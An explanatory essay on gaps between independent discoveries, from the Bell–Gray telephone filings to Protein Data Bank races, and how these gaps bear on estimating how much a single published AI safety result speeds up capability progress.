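# Gaps between independent discoveries, and how far a single AI result can move the field

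## What the gap between two independent discoveries can tell us

A multiple is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. The telephone is among the best-known cases. On 14 February 1876, the US Patent Office received a patent application from Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf in Boston. A few hours later, it received a caveat from Elisha Gray, a professional inventor of telegraph equipment. A caveat was a formal notice of an idea that the inventor still meant to develop. Both documents described how to send speech down a wire by varying the resistance of an electrical circuit.

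The few hours between Bell's and Gray's filings probably understate how long the world would have waited for the telephone without Bell. In *Two Paths to the Telephone*, the historian David Hounshell (1981) recounts that Gray concluded in January 1875 that some fairly simple device could transmit the voice, months before Bell became convinced of the same thing. Gray set the idea aside because he wanted to build a telegraph that could carry many messages over one wire, which telegraph companies would pay well for. In October 1875 he told his attorney that a talking telegraph had no commercial value at present. Later that month he saw two boys playing with a tin-can telephone and realized how to build an electrical one, but he didn't sketch it for more than three months (two, according to a caption in the same article).

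When Bell's application turned out to have arrived before Gray's caveat, Gray's attorney advised against a contest, his financial backer told him to stick to telegraphy, and Gray dropped the matter. In June 1876 he watched Bell demonstrate a telephone in Philadelphia and still expected it to have little commercial value. So although Gray filed only a few hours after Bell, he might have taken years to give anyone a telephone, or might never have tried.

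Gray might also have done it quite soon. Without Bell, no rival application would have competed with Gray's caveat, and Gray did intend to patent the device. Bell's partner, Gardiner Hubbard, was just as keen on the multi-message telegraph and just as unenthusiastic about the telephone, and Bell went ahead anyway. The two men's work was also connected, since Bell had sped up his experiments in the spring of 1874 after he learned of Gray's. Without Bell, Gray would probably have acted differently too, but nobody can now check how.

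The gap is the time between the first and second independent discoveries of the same thing. For the two telephone filings, it was a matter of hours. The replacement delay is how much later a result would have arrived if its first discoverer had not found it. Historians can sometimes measure the gap, but they cannot observe the replacement delay because it depends on what would have happened without the first discovery. The gap is a good estimate of the delay only if the second discoverer had found the same thing and would have brought it to the world without help.

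Most discoveries are singletons, meaning that only one person or team is known to have made them, so there is no gap to measure. A singleton still has a replacement delay, but we can't tell from the record of that one discovery whether the delay is three weeks or three centuries.

### Why AI safety researchers ask

People who work on AI safety, the attempt to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have a practical reason to care about replacement delays, because some of their findings also help to build more capable systems. Suppose a team looking for ways to inspect what a neural network has learned finds a trick that makes training cheaper. If the team publishes the trick, every developer can use it. Researchers who think AI is already advancing too fast will see that as a harm to weigh against any safety benefit of the work.

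The amount of harm depends on when someone else would have found the trick. If another laboratory was going to find it next month, the team has sped up the field by about a month at most, but the team is responsible for much more harm if nobody was going to find it for ten years.

The size of an advance is the progress a result brings at once, measured in months of the field's ordinary progress. The field advance is how much earlier the whole field reaches a given level of capability because one result came early. A trick could be worth six months of ordinary progress and still produce a field advance of a couple of weeks, if someone else would have found it two weeks later. Calculating the field advance from the size of an advance requires assumptions about how developers use a result, but any such calculation includes the replacement delay.

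The evidence on replacement delays comes mostly from outside AI, and interest in it is old. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963), who gave multiples their name, traced the idea back some 350 years to Francis Bacon. He noted that two sociologists had compiled a list of about 150 cases forty years earlier, and that no one had taken the subject much further since. We know about the scientists who made the same discovery, he wrote, but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed to solve it. This matters for claims that a discovery was inevitable, because if fewer people had been working on the problem, it might not have been solved in that period at all.

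### How disclosure cuts the record short

The disclosure window is the time from when a team makes a discovery until other researchers learn of it. During this time, the team checks the work, writes it up and waits for a journal or a patent office. If a team finds a result on 1 January and the rest of the field learns of it on 31 December, the disclosure window is twelve months.

Suppose one team publishes a result in January and a second team finds it independently in June. Both have a fair claim to it, and a historian can record a gap of five months. Now suppose the second team was on course to find the result the following June instead. Its members read the paper in January and stop, because they have little reason to carry on. Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that patents protect only whoever came first and academic credit mostly goes the same way, so inventors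 search the patents and researchers search the literature before they put years into a project. The seventeen-month gap never occurs, and the discovery is recorded as a singleton.

Long gaps are absent from the record because disclosure stops others from searching, an effect called truncation. In a made-up example, five discoveries, if left undisclosed, would have been repeated by someone else after 2 months, 9 months, 3 years, 20 years and 80 years, an average of nearly 21 years. With a twelve-month window, a historian finds two pairs and three singletons. If the historian sets the singletons aside because they have no gap to measure, the average delay comes out at five and a half months, which is too short by a factor of more than forty.

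Gray stopped pursuing the telephone within days of hearing about Bell's patent application, so he never built a working one independently, and there is no date to compare with Bell's.

A window can stay open after publication, because people who never saw the paper can still make the discovery independently. Merton observed that scientists have often published a new idea or finding that everyone else overlooked until somebody discovered it again. Partial news that leaks early can spur a rival on, as word of Gray's experiments spurred Bell, but a finished result usually leads people to work on something else.

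Because of truncation, people have long disagreed about what singletons are. Merton argued in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples and that singletons are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). The historian John Hedley Brooke summarizes the argument as saying that singletons are merely forestalled multiples. He cites as one of Merton's better reasons that scientists worry constantly about priority, which would be odd if nobody else were likely to make the same discovery. Clancy leans the other way. He thinks the lists of famous cases show only that several people can have the same idea, and that it is quite plausible that if a typical paper or patent were erased from history, nobody would reproduce it within twenty years.

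These two positions are closer than they look, and the disagreement that matters is over how likely someone else is to make the same discovery in a given period. If that chance is steady and above zero, somebody eventually will, and Merton is right that every discovery is a multiple in principle. But his description fits both a discovery that someone else would have made three weeks later and one that would have taken another ninety years, so it doesn't tell us how much difference one discoverer made.

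### From a duplicated share to a delay

We can estimate the rediscovery rate by using the singletons instead of discarding them. This rate is the chance per unit of time that someone else makes the same discovery without having heard of it. The duplicated share is the fraction of discoveries that someone else also makes within the disclosure window.

Assume that this rate stays constant for as long as the result stays undisclosed. Call it *r*. The chance that nobody else has found the result after a time *t* is then e^(−*rt*), just as with the chance that a radioactive atom has not yet decayed. Set *t* equal to the disclosure window, and that expression becomes the fraction of discoveries with no twin, which is one minus the duplicated share. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

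rediscovery rate = −ln(1 − duplicated share) / disclosure window

and, since the average wait for an event with a constant rate is one divided by that rate,

mean replacement delay = 1 / rediscovery rate.

When the duplicated share is small, the logarithm hardly matters and the mean delay is close to the window divided by the share. If 3% of discoveries are independently duplicated within a year, the mean delay is about 1 / 0.03, or 33 years.

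The same assumption also predicts how far apart the recorded pairs will lie. Their mean gap is

1 / rediscovery rate − disclosure window × (1 − duplicated share) / duplicated share.

Two imaginary fields each have a disclosure window of twelve months. In the slow field, the rediscovery rate is 0.03 a year. In the fast field, half of all ideas would be found again within three months. The middle column below shows a third case, with a 10% yearly chance of being scooped, meaning that another team publishes the same result first. Clancy offers that figure as an illustration for important papers.

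| | Slow field | Important papers (Clancy's illustration) | Fast field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery rate | 0.03 a year | 0.105 a year | 2.77 a year |
| Mean replacement delay | 33 years | 9.5 years | 4.3 months |
| Duplicated share in 12 months | 3% | 10% | 94% |
| Mean gap between recorded pairs | 6.0 months | 5.9 months | 3.5 months |

The mean replacement delay in the slow field is more than ninety times that in the fast field. The recorded gaps differ by a factor of less than two. A historian who collected only the pairs would find that independent discoverers in both fields tend to finish within a few months of one another, and might well conclude that in both fields science had plenty of people in reserve. In the slow field that conclusion would be wrong about 97 discoveries in every hundred, or at any rate about most of them. (Half of all ideas there wait longer than 23 years.)

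The six-month average gap in the slow field almost entirely reflects the length of the twelve-month window, not how hard the ideas are to find. When the rate of discovery is low, a second discovery that falls inside the window is about equally likely to fall anywhere in it, so on average it falls in the middle. With a two-year window, the recorded pairs would be about a year apart on average, even though the ideas would be just as hard to find.

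The rate could in principle still be recovered from the gaps alone, because a higher rate bunches the second discoveries toward the start of the window, but the effect is tiny unless the field is very fast. Between the first two columns of the table, the mean delay falls from 33 years to under ten, while the mean recorded gap shrinks by about two days. Detecting a difference that small at two standard errors would take roughly 8,500 pairs with reliable dates. The duplicated share rises from 3% to 10% over the same comparison, and a few hundred discoveries would be enough to detect that change.

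### How far to trust the formula

Clancy makes essentially this calculation in a different form. He starts with a 2–3% yearly chance of being scooped, roughly what he infers from several studies of academic papers, and assumes that this chance stays the same if the author drops the project. The probability that nobody publishes the idea in the next twenty years is then 54–67%. If the 2–3% instead covers a two-year project, the probability rises to 74–82%. With a 10% yearly chance, it is 12%.

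The estimated mean delay depends as much on how long the results stayed hidden as on the share that was duplicated in that time. A duplicated share of 3% over twelve months implies a mean delay of 33 years, and the same share over twenty-four months implies 66. The mean delay therefore can't be calculated from a reported share unless the report also gives the length of the window.

Missing twins push the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose a team is about to finish a project when it learns that another team has finished first, so it shelves the work and tells nobody. The discovery was duplicated but is recorded as a singleton. If half of all real twins go unrecorded in this way, a recorded share of 3% means a true share of 6%, and the mean delay drops from 33 years to 16, even if the recorded gaps stay the same.

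The assumption of a constant rate is a more serious worry. Clancy points out that the rate could rise or fall over time. A missed idea may become easier to see as researchers fill in the work around it, or the field may move on and leave nobody looking in that direction. One year of observation cannot show which will happen over the next thirty, yet the 33-year figure depends on extrapolating from that year. It is better read as "far longer than the observation window, if the rate stays constant" than as a forecast.

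The formula also assumes that every idea is equally likely to be rediscovered. Suppose that, of a hundred discoveries, three are so obvious that someone else is bound to make them within the year, and the other ninety-seven would never occur to anyone again. The duplicated share is 3%, so the formula gives a mean delay of 33 years, which is wrong for all hundred. Real fields are presumably less extreme, but Clancy thinks duplication is much more common among ideas whose importance people can see in advance. He expects the most fragile discoveries to be ideas that turn out to matter but did not look promising beforehand, since few people are pursuing those. A rate for a whole field can therefore be a poor guide to a single result. A safety team that solves a problem every laboratory is working on should expect a much shorter delay than the average, while a team with a result in a neglected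 area should expect a longer one.

Even with these corrections, we can learn little from the gap alone. Each correction adjusts an estimate based on the share of discoveries that were duplicated, so we need that share first. We would expect to see pairs of discoveries six months apart if a second discovery typically took ten years, and also if it took a thousand. Finding the share requires counting the discoveries that were made only once, which the historical lists of multiple discoveries leave out.

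Even a careful count of independent discoveries depends on judgments about what to include. One is whether two results are the same. This is hard to judge for the telephone because, according to Hounshell, the first commercial instruments were little more than improved versions of the magnet-and-diaphragm device that Bell had tested in 1875, rather than of the variable-resistance transmitter that appeared in both his filing and Gray's. Another is whether the results were independent, which is disputed even for Bell and Gray. Connelly reports in *Bell's Heart On The Line* that some historians have suggested Bell worked some of Gray's ideas into his application. Dates are also difficult to compare because they may mark a discovery or only its publication. Bell filed hours before Gray, but Gray had concluded months before Bell that a simple device could carry speech. According to Invention &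 Technology's *The Bell-Gray Controversy*, Bell was still looking for a practical way to turn sound into electricity when he filed.

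## Historical lists of multiple discoveries

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) contains the list that later writers on multiple discoveries usually start from. It gives 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. According to *Convergence*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* (2010), Ogburn and Thomas, two sociologists at Columbia University, searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for every parallel case they could find between 1420 and 1901. The website Heleo quotes their remark that the list "could be extended considerably by further research."

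Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, even though nobody can know beforehand what it will be. Their example, which Kelly quotes, is the electric railroad, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. Ogburn and Thomas thought it was bound to follow once the railroad and the electric motor existed. If they were right, somebody will eventually combine the parts a culture provides, and it matters little who does it.

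Six people independently invented the electric railroad, which is good evidence that it would have been invented without any particular one of them. But the number of inventors doesn't show when it would have been invented, since the six could have worked within one year or across fifty. Merton's claim that every discovery is in principle a multiple also leaves the timing open.

### Gaps in thirteen dated cases

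The table below lists the calculated gaps for thirteen cases. The dates come from Kelly, Merton's 1963 paper, and Brian Potter's article *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) on his site Construction Physics.

| Discovery | Discoverers | Gap | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquefaction of oxygen | At least two people | About a month | Kelly |
| Transistor, working device | Bell Labs, 1948; two German physicists in Paris | 2 months | Kelly |
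| Ink-jet printer | Canon and Hewlett-Packard, 1977 | Some months | Kelly |
| Sunspots | Galileo and three others, 1611 | Under a year | Kelly |
| Prediction of Neptune | Adams and Le Verrier, 1846 | Under a year | Kelly |
| Integrated circuit | Kilby and Noyce, 1959 | Under a year | Potter |
| Electron microscope | A Berlin team, 1931; Rüdenberg, 1932 | About 1 year | Potter |
| Steam turbine | De Laval, 1882; Parsons, 1884 | 2 years | Potter |
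| Logarithms | Bürgi, then Napier | 3 years | Kelly |
| Electric telegraph | Salvá, 1804; Sömmerring, 1809 | 5 years | Potter |
| A result about ellipsoids | Hamilton, then Joachimsthal | 10 years | Merton |
| Transistor, as a concept | Lilienfeld, 1926; Bell Labs, 1948 | 22 years | Potter |
| Numbering a book's tables by page | Dunlap and Kurtz, 1932; Wallis and Roberts, 1956 | 24 years | Merton |

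The median gap is about a year, and six of the thirteen gaps are shorter. Writers found these cases worth retelling, so the median doesn't describe discoveries in general. The dates are also rough. About half of all pairs of discoveries made six months apart will fall in the same calendar year and look simultaneous, while the rest will look a year apart. Popular accounts can even get the order wrong. Kelly says Gray reached the patent office three hours before Bell, while Hounshell says Bell arrived first.

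The long gaps at the bottom of the table are possible because news of the first discovery didn't reach the second discoverer. The mathematician William Rowan Hamilton had published his work on ellipsoids in what he called "a long extinct periodical", and he supposed Joachimsthal had never heard of it. Julius Lilienfeld patented something like a transistor in 1926, but Potter thinks Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the day. Bell Labs learned of the patent when it went to file its own.

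The page-numbering case may not be a multiple discovery. When an economist wrote to the statistician W. Allen Wallis about the 1932 handbook, Wallis replied that a copy was almost certainly in his office. He couldn't recall looking inside, but he thought he might have seen the numbering system, forgotten it and then thought of it "fresh". Merton calls this cryptomnesia, in which someone mistakes a forgotten memory for a new idea. People can do this with their own ideas too. The physiologist Otto Loewi woke one night with the idea for an experiment that proved nerves transmit impulses chemically. Years later a former student reminded him that he had reported the basic idea eighteen years before that night.

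A discoverer can honestly believe he worked alone and be wrong. If Wallis did copy the numbering system, the 24-year gap is only the time he took to read about the earlier work, so we can't use it to estimate how much later the discovery would have come without Dunlap and Kurtz.

### Merton and Barber's 264 cases

Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber made a more intensive study of 264 multiples (261, according to Potter). In their preliminary results, 92% of the 36 multiples from before 1700 led to strenuous disputes over who was first. The share was 72% in the eighteenth century, 74% in the first half of the nineteenth, 59% in the second half, and 33% in the first half of the twentieth.

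Merton suggested that scientists were coming to realize that, with so many investigators in every field, someone else was likely to make the same discovery. He also thought the growth of teamwork might have changed what they worried about, since a member of a large team may care more about getting credit within the team than about beating a rival elsewhere. Among 414 papers on the measurement of physical constants, 93% of those from before 1920 had a single author, compared with 26% of those since 1940.

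Some of the fall could instead come from differences in the surviving evidence. Two people who quarreled in 1650 left angry letters, while two who never noticed each other may have left no sign that they had made the same discovery. By 1930, a pair who never quarreled would usually have left two dated journal articles. An early list that depends on records of quarrels will therefore show a high share of them, however often scientists actually quarreled. Either way, the percentages measure how discoverers behaved after learning of each other, and a fall from 92% to 33% is compatible with gaps that grew, shrank or stayed the same.

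Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, argued against explaining discoveries by individual genius. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he cited results of Henry Cavendish's that remained unknown after his death and that others rediscovered. Great scientists appear in many multiples, and from this Merton concluded in the 1963 paper that a genius is equivalent to a considerable array of lesser scientists, who between them would eventually have made the same discoveries. The psychologist Dean Simonton later found that scientists with more pages in encyclopedias had taken part in more multiples. Kelly reports that the physicist Lord Kelvin was involved in thirty.

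Kelvin's thirty multiple discoveries don't mean that his work was easier to replace than a minor physicist's. He made far more discoveries, so we would expect other scientists to have duplicated more of them. Historians are also more likely to find a famous scientist's unpublished duplicates because, as Kelly observes in another context, they carefully examine only the notebooks of great scientists.

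Merton's caution about the people who worked on a problem and failed was a reply to officials who wanted to stop "wasteful duplication" by funding one group for each problem. They reasoned that when a discovery is a multiple, all but one of its discoverers were unnecessary. If ten teams each have a 20% chance of solving a problem within five years, on average two of them succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A historian will probably find a multiple and may call the solution inevitable. Removing one team lowers the chance of a solution only to 87%, but funding two teams instead of ten lowers it to 36%.

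A historian who finds two teams that made the same discovery can't tell whether eight others tried and failed. The number of failed teams matters less for judging whether someone else would have made the discovery without one of the successful teams, since the remaining teams would have kept working on it anyway. It matters a great deal for judging whether the result would have appeared in a smaller field, or in one that most people had left.

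### Why recorded gaps grew shorter

Kelly also reports that in Simonton's historical cases, duplicates became more frequent over the centuries and the time between the first and last discovery in a multiple shrank. Discoverers may have become easier to replace, but faster mail would also have shortened the gaps. Kelly notes that ten years could once pass between the announcement of an invention and the last researcher hearing of it.

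In the slow field from earlier, where the mean replacement delay is 33 years, recorded pairs would be 4.7 years apart on average with a ten-year disclosure window and six months apart with a one-year window. Shortening the window from ten years to one would also reduce the share of discoveries that are duplicated from 26% to 3%. This goes against the increase in duplicates that Kelly describes, but a growing number of scientists could explain that increase, since they would make more discoveries and so produce more pairs even if the duplicated share fell.

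The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner tested a communication theory of multiple discoveries in 1983. The theory accounts for truncation, because news of a discovery lowers the chance that anyone will make it again.

Compilers also cannot record rediscoveries made after their lists are finished. Someone drawing up a list in 1922 could find that an idea from 1600 had turned up again three hundred years later, but for an idea from 1900, the longest possible gap was 22 years. Gaps will therefore seem to shrink toward the date of the list, even if nothing about science has changed. Kelly's measure is sensitive to this because it runs from the first discovery to the last. For the telegraph, the first two entries in Potter's account are five years apart, but Samuel Morse started in 1832, 28 years after Salvá's proposal, apparently without knowing of the earlier work.

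### Estimating singletons from doublets and triplets

A doublet is a multiple with two discoverers, and a triplet has three. If doublets greatly outnumber triplets, extra discoverers must be scarce, and there were probably a great many singletons, which have only one. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used this reasoning in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) to estimate what the lists leave out, and Simonton developed it in the late 1970s. Price compared scientists to blindfolded men picking apples, with several hands landing on some apples, one hand on others, and none on the rest.

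If the hands land at random and every apple is equally easy to reach, the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare and independent events fall on the same target. Let *m* be the average number of discoverers per available idea. The fraction of ideas with exactly *k* discoverers is e^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!. Dividing one term by the next gives three short formulas:

*m* = 3 × triplets / doublets

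singletons = 2 × doublets / *m*

ideas that nobody found = singletons / *m*.

Suppose a historian's list has 180 doublets and 60 triplets. Then *m* is 1, and the historian infers 360 singletons and another 360 ideas that nobody found. Multiples then make up about 42% of all discoveries, including the few larger multiples that the model predicts.

Kelly reports that Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, for a total of 1,546 cases, and that the numbers of doublets, triplets and so on followed a Poisson pattern. Kelly takes this as support for inevitability, because the discoverers look interchangeable. But under the same model, interchangeable discoverers can still miss many discoveries. If *m* is the average number of times each available discovery is made in the period, 37% go unmade when *m* is 1, and 61% when *m* is 0.5.

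The estimate of the singletons is also fragile. It can go badly wrong in at least two ways without the list looking any different.

| | Model correct | List misses half the doublets | Obscure ideas added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublets on the list | 180 | 180 | 185 |
| Triplets on the list | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Singletons the historian infers | 360 | 360 | 380 |
| True number of singletons | 360 | 1,440 | 1,350 |
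| True share of multiples among discoveries | 42% | 23% | 16% |

The middle column assumes that triplets are easier to notice than doublets, perhaps because three claimants attract more attention than two, and that the historian misses half of the doublets. The last column assumes that the historian misses nothing, but that there are also 100,000 obscure ideas alongside the popular ones, averaging 0.01 discoverers each. Those ideas produce 990 singletons, five doublets and almost no triplets. The historian sees practically the same list as before and cannot tell that the number of singletons has nearly quadrupled.

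Different assumptions about how scientists communicate can also produce the same mix of doublets and triplets but imply different numbers of ideas that nobody found. The Poisson pattern itself is disputed, since *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found a long-tailed distribution of multiples in citation data.

Even a perfect fit to the counts would not give the delay between discoveries in years. Under the constant-rate assumption from the earlier calculation, a first discovery opens the disclosure window, and the number of further discoveries inside it follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the rediscovery rate times the window. The ratio of triplets to doublets is half that mean. With 60 triplets and 180 doublets, the mean is two thirds, which implies 270 singletons instead of 360 and a mean replacement delay of one and a half times the window. That delay is eighteen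 months if the news takes a year to reach everyone and fifteen years if it takes a decade.

### Potter's count of major inventions

Potter avoided having to guess the singletons by starting from a list of inventions rather than a list of multiples. He took Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which covers inventions with a profound, global and lasting effect, and kept about 190 that date from 1800 to 1970. He then looked for other inventors of each one.

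Potter accepted three kinds of parallel work: a description of the idea, a serious attempt to build it, and a success or near-success. A description or an attempt counted only if the approach could plausibly have worked. Lilienfeld's patent qualified, and so did Wilhelm Ostwald's failed attempt to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, an approach that later worked for Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch. Potter left out efforts that looked derivative, such as Thomas Hancock's work on vulcanized rubber, which seems to have begun only after he got a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Where sources described two efforts as independent, Potter generally accepted that.

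Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55%) had some kind of parallel effort, and 72 (38%) had parallel successes or near-successes. For the other 33 of the 105, other people had the idea or worked seriously on it, but nobody else came close to making it work. The shares didn't vary much by decade or type of invention, although parallel successes may have become somewhat less common in the twentieth century.

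These shares are far above the 2–3% a year that Clancy infers for academic papers. Potter suspects that the most important inventions solve problems that attract many people. One of his examples is stainless steel. Corrosion was a large, obvious problem, and seven men in four countries discovered the material independently. He doubts that anyone could repeat the exercise for minor inventions, because hardly anybody writes about them.

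The legal scholar Mark Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writing that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that almost all of them were invented simultaneously or nearly simultaneously by independent teams. Potter's count doesn't support "almost all", even with the failed attempts and paper descriptions included. If Lemley means lists like Ogburn and Thomas's, the compilers had already left out inventions with only one inventor.

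Converting Potter's 38% into a delay requires a disclosure window, and he doesn't use one. If all 72 parallel successes had fallen within such a window, the mean replacement delay would be 2.1 times the window's length, or about four years for a two-year window and 42 years for a twenty-year one. Some of his parallels wouldn't fit in any reasonable window. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper over the 45 years from 1786 to 1831, when Cyrus McCormick first ran his.

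Potter also sees weak evidence in his list against Clancy's worry about ideas that turn out to matter only later. The list includes some inventions of that kind, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiples is still high. He admits that he would have to separate these from inventions whose importance was obvious at the time, which would be very hard. The timeline also leaves out ideas that everybody missed, because they never became historic inventions, so the ideas most at risk of being lost are the least likely to be counted.

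### Deciding whether two discoveries are the same

The transistor appears twice in the table of gaps, with a gap of two months if the discovery is a working device and 22 years if it is the concept. In *Multiple Discovery*, Ione (1999) defines a multiple as two or more scientists or inventors independently expressing a "similar" theory, form, model or invention. Much of the argument about the lists is over how similar the discoveries must be to count as a multiple.

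The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that entries on such lists often group different inventions under one name. In 1978 the historian Edward Constant examined the diversity of steam turbines and Pelton water wheels, each of which someone compiling a list could easily enter as a single invention with several inventors. Potter counts the steam turbine as a multiple but notes that De Laval's turbine was of a different type from Parsons's. In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test, which credits people with a discovery only if it was part of the central message of their work.

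Kelly answers by separating the general idea from its particular form. He cites a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Their filaments, wires and bases differed, and he thinks the electric bulb was inevitable but none of those details were. He treats Neptune similarly. Adams and Le Verrier calculated different orbits, which happened to coincide in 1846, so both led to the same planet.

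For replacement delays, a second discovery should count if people who relied on the first could have used it instead. The details need not be identical, and a shared name is not enough. An astronomer in 1846 could have found Neptune from either man's calculation, so the difference in orbits didn't matter. Most of the early light bulbs fail this test. According to Potter, they often worked but were impractical. A city that wanted electric lighting in 1880 could not have used a bulb that was useless outside a workshop. Joseph Swan, who patented a bulb the same year as Edison, is a much better candidate for Edison's replacement than the 23 earlier inventors.

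Patinkin's test is useful here too, because people seldom develop an idea they regard as a sideline. Gray, for example, had the telephone but thought it commercially worthless. But applying the test strictly would exclude some genuine substitutes. A researcher who mentions a result in passing may return to it once its value becomes clear, and the delay could then be quite short.

Compilers can make the opposite mistake and miss a multiple because the two versions have different names. The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca complained for more than thirty-five years that Vilfredo Pareto had taken his idea of a "political class" and renamed it the "elite". According to Merton, Mosca readily accepted that at least two other contemporaries had reached much the same conclusions independently, but not that Pareto had. A compiler who noticed the connection would still have to decide whether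 to believe Mosca's accusation.

### The discoveries that lists leave out

Clancy points out that lists like Ogburn and Thomas's are not attempts to survey all ideas, so even a much longer list would not show how common multiple discoveries are.

The lists also leave out work that researchers set aside. Kelly quotes a 1949 note by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who had started on a set of questions, saw that several other authors were following the same line, and dropped them for something else. The note doesn't show how much longer he would have needed to find the answer.

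Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 multiples could have the same names and dates under very different mean replacement delays, depending on how many discoveries it was drawn from. Suppose news of each discovery took a year to spread. If the pool contained 300 discoveries, 49% of them would be duplicated and the mean replacement delay would be about eighteen months. If it contained 15,000, 1% would be duplicated and the delay would be about a century.

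## Surveys of scientists and the record of protein structures

A survey of scientists can count the discoveries that lists of multiples leave out, because it includes scientists who had no rivals. In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and he published the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). He asked whether they had ever been "anticipated", the older word for "scooped". Clancy reports that 63% said yes, and that 16% said it had happened more than once. When Hagstrom asked how much they worried about it happening to their current research, 1.2% replied that it already had.

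Clancy uses the 1.2% to estimate the risk of being scooped over a whole project. He assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project and that the risk is the same at every stage. Half the risk would then still lie ahead, so the chance over the whole project is about twice 1.2%, or roughly 2.5%.

That estimate could be too low, because a scientist who dropped a project after being scooped would have answered the questionnaire about their new project. If half of scooped scientists gave up at once, the true risk was nearer 5%. The estimate could also be too high, because longer projects are more likely to be under way on the day of a survey. Suppose half of all projects take one year and half take three. Three quarters of the respondents would then be working on three-year projects, and the risk for an average project would be about 1.9%.

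The career figures give a rough check. At 2.5% a project, a scientist would need about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of at least one scoop. Hagstrom's older respondents may well have done that many, but the younger ones surely hadn't. If the average was 20, the risk must have been about 5%. (The answers don't fit a constant risk very well in any case. If 63% of scientists lose at least one race by chance, at least 26% should lose two or more, and only 16% said they had. Perhaps people forget, or stay away from crowded problems after the first time.)

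The survey also doesn't show how far along the scooped scientists were. Someone who reads a rival's paper three months into a two-year project has been scooped, but hasn't made the discovery and might never have made it. To count real duplicates, we need a record of what each team had finished before it learned of the other's work.

### Secret deposits in the Protein Data Bank

Structural biologists have such a record. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules, mostly proteins. They usually do this by growing crystals of the protein, firing x-rays at them and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. They then upload the structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Most journals have required this since the early 1990s.

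The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the archive to find teams that had solved the same structure without knowing about each other. A team normally deposits its structure at about the time it submits its paper, and the archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper appears. Even the journal's editors and reviewers see only a receipt. If the team never publishes, the archive releases the structure after a year. A team that gives up after depositing its structure therefore still leaves a record, so Hill and Stein regard the archive as a nearly complete census.

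Hill and Stein's *Online Appendix* (2024) explains how they identify a race. The archive groups proteins by how closely their amino-acid sequences match. In each group with two or more deposits, Hill and Stein find the first structure that the archive released. They discard later structures that share an author with it or were deposited after its release. In the races that remain, the teams had finished their structures before they could see each other's. Hill and Stein count a match of 50% as the same protein, and the penalty for losing a race is much the same when they require 100%.

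One of their examples is a protein complex involved in metabolism, which teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, both solved.

| Stage | Leiden | Irvine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected x-ray data | 3 February 2012 | 14 September 2012 | 7 months, Leiden ahead |
| Deposited structure | 3 April 2013 | 27 March 2013 | 1 week, Irvine ahead |
| Structure became public | 21 August 2013 | 19 June 2013 | 2 months, Irvine ahead |

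The gap is one week if we date the discoveries by deposit and two months if we date them by release. The Leiden team had been seven months ahead at the experimental stage, so publication order is a poor guide to which team was better placed to make the discovery alone.

Another example shows how easily a pair can drop out of the count. Two American teams solved the structure of a protein that helps the immune system recognize pathogens. The National Institutes of Health team deposited its structure on 27 June 2005, and the archive released the Scripps Research Institute team's version the next day. If the National Institutes of Health team had deposited its structure two days later, after that release, the pair would have been disqualified, even though both teams would have done the same work.

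### How many structures had a twin

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. The races involved 3,279 projects, or about 5% of the total. They also put the chance that a project loses a race at 2.9%, which Clancy mistakenly describes as the share of proteins with multiple independent discoveries. The two percentages differ because a race between two teams involves two projects but has only one loser.

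The duplicated share should count each pair of twins as one discovery. That gives 1,611 duplicated discoveries out of about 65,600, or 2.5%, so Clancy's number is close to correct. The remaining difference probably comes from ties. Hill and Stein wanted a clear winner, so they left out races in which the two structures came out less than two weeks apart. Their 2.9% is based on 67,933 projects, 636 more than the main count. If those 636 projects are 318 tied pairs, the chance of losing is 2.9%.

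The total of 67,297 projects may be too large a base for calculating the duplicated share, because nobody can race to be first with a structure that is already public. The archive held only 30,153 groups of proteins at the 50% level, so more than half of the projects must have involved a protein similar to one in another project. Dividing the 1,611 races by the 30,153 groups gives 5.3%. This figure is also rough, because the groups include proteins from outside the study period and some of the races were between closer matches within a group. A duplicated share of between 2.5% and 5% seems reasonable.

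In an earlier version of *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2020) put the average disclosure window, from deposit to release, at 6.5 months and the median at 5.1, much shorter than the one or two years Clancy assumed. Under the constant-rate formula, a share of 2.5% in 6.5 months implies an average replacement delay of about 22 years, and a share of 5.3% implies about ten.

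The apparent agreement with Hagstrom is mostly luck, because his scientists could lose to a rival at any point in a project, while the archive's 2.9% covers only the last few months. Hill and Stein also looked for teams that had collected their x-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Among the races with suitable dates, they found 1,778 of these teams, compared with 979 that had already deposited. Counting both groups raises the risk of losing from about 2.5% to about 7% per project, nearly three times Clancy's estimate from Hagstrom.

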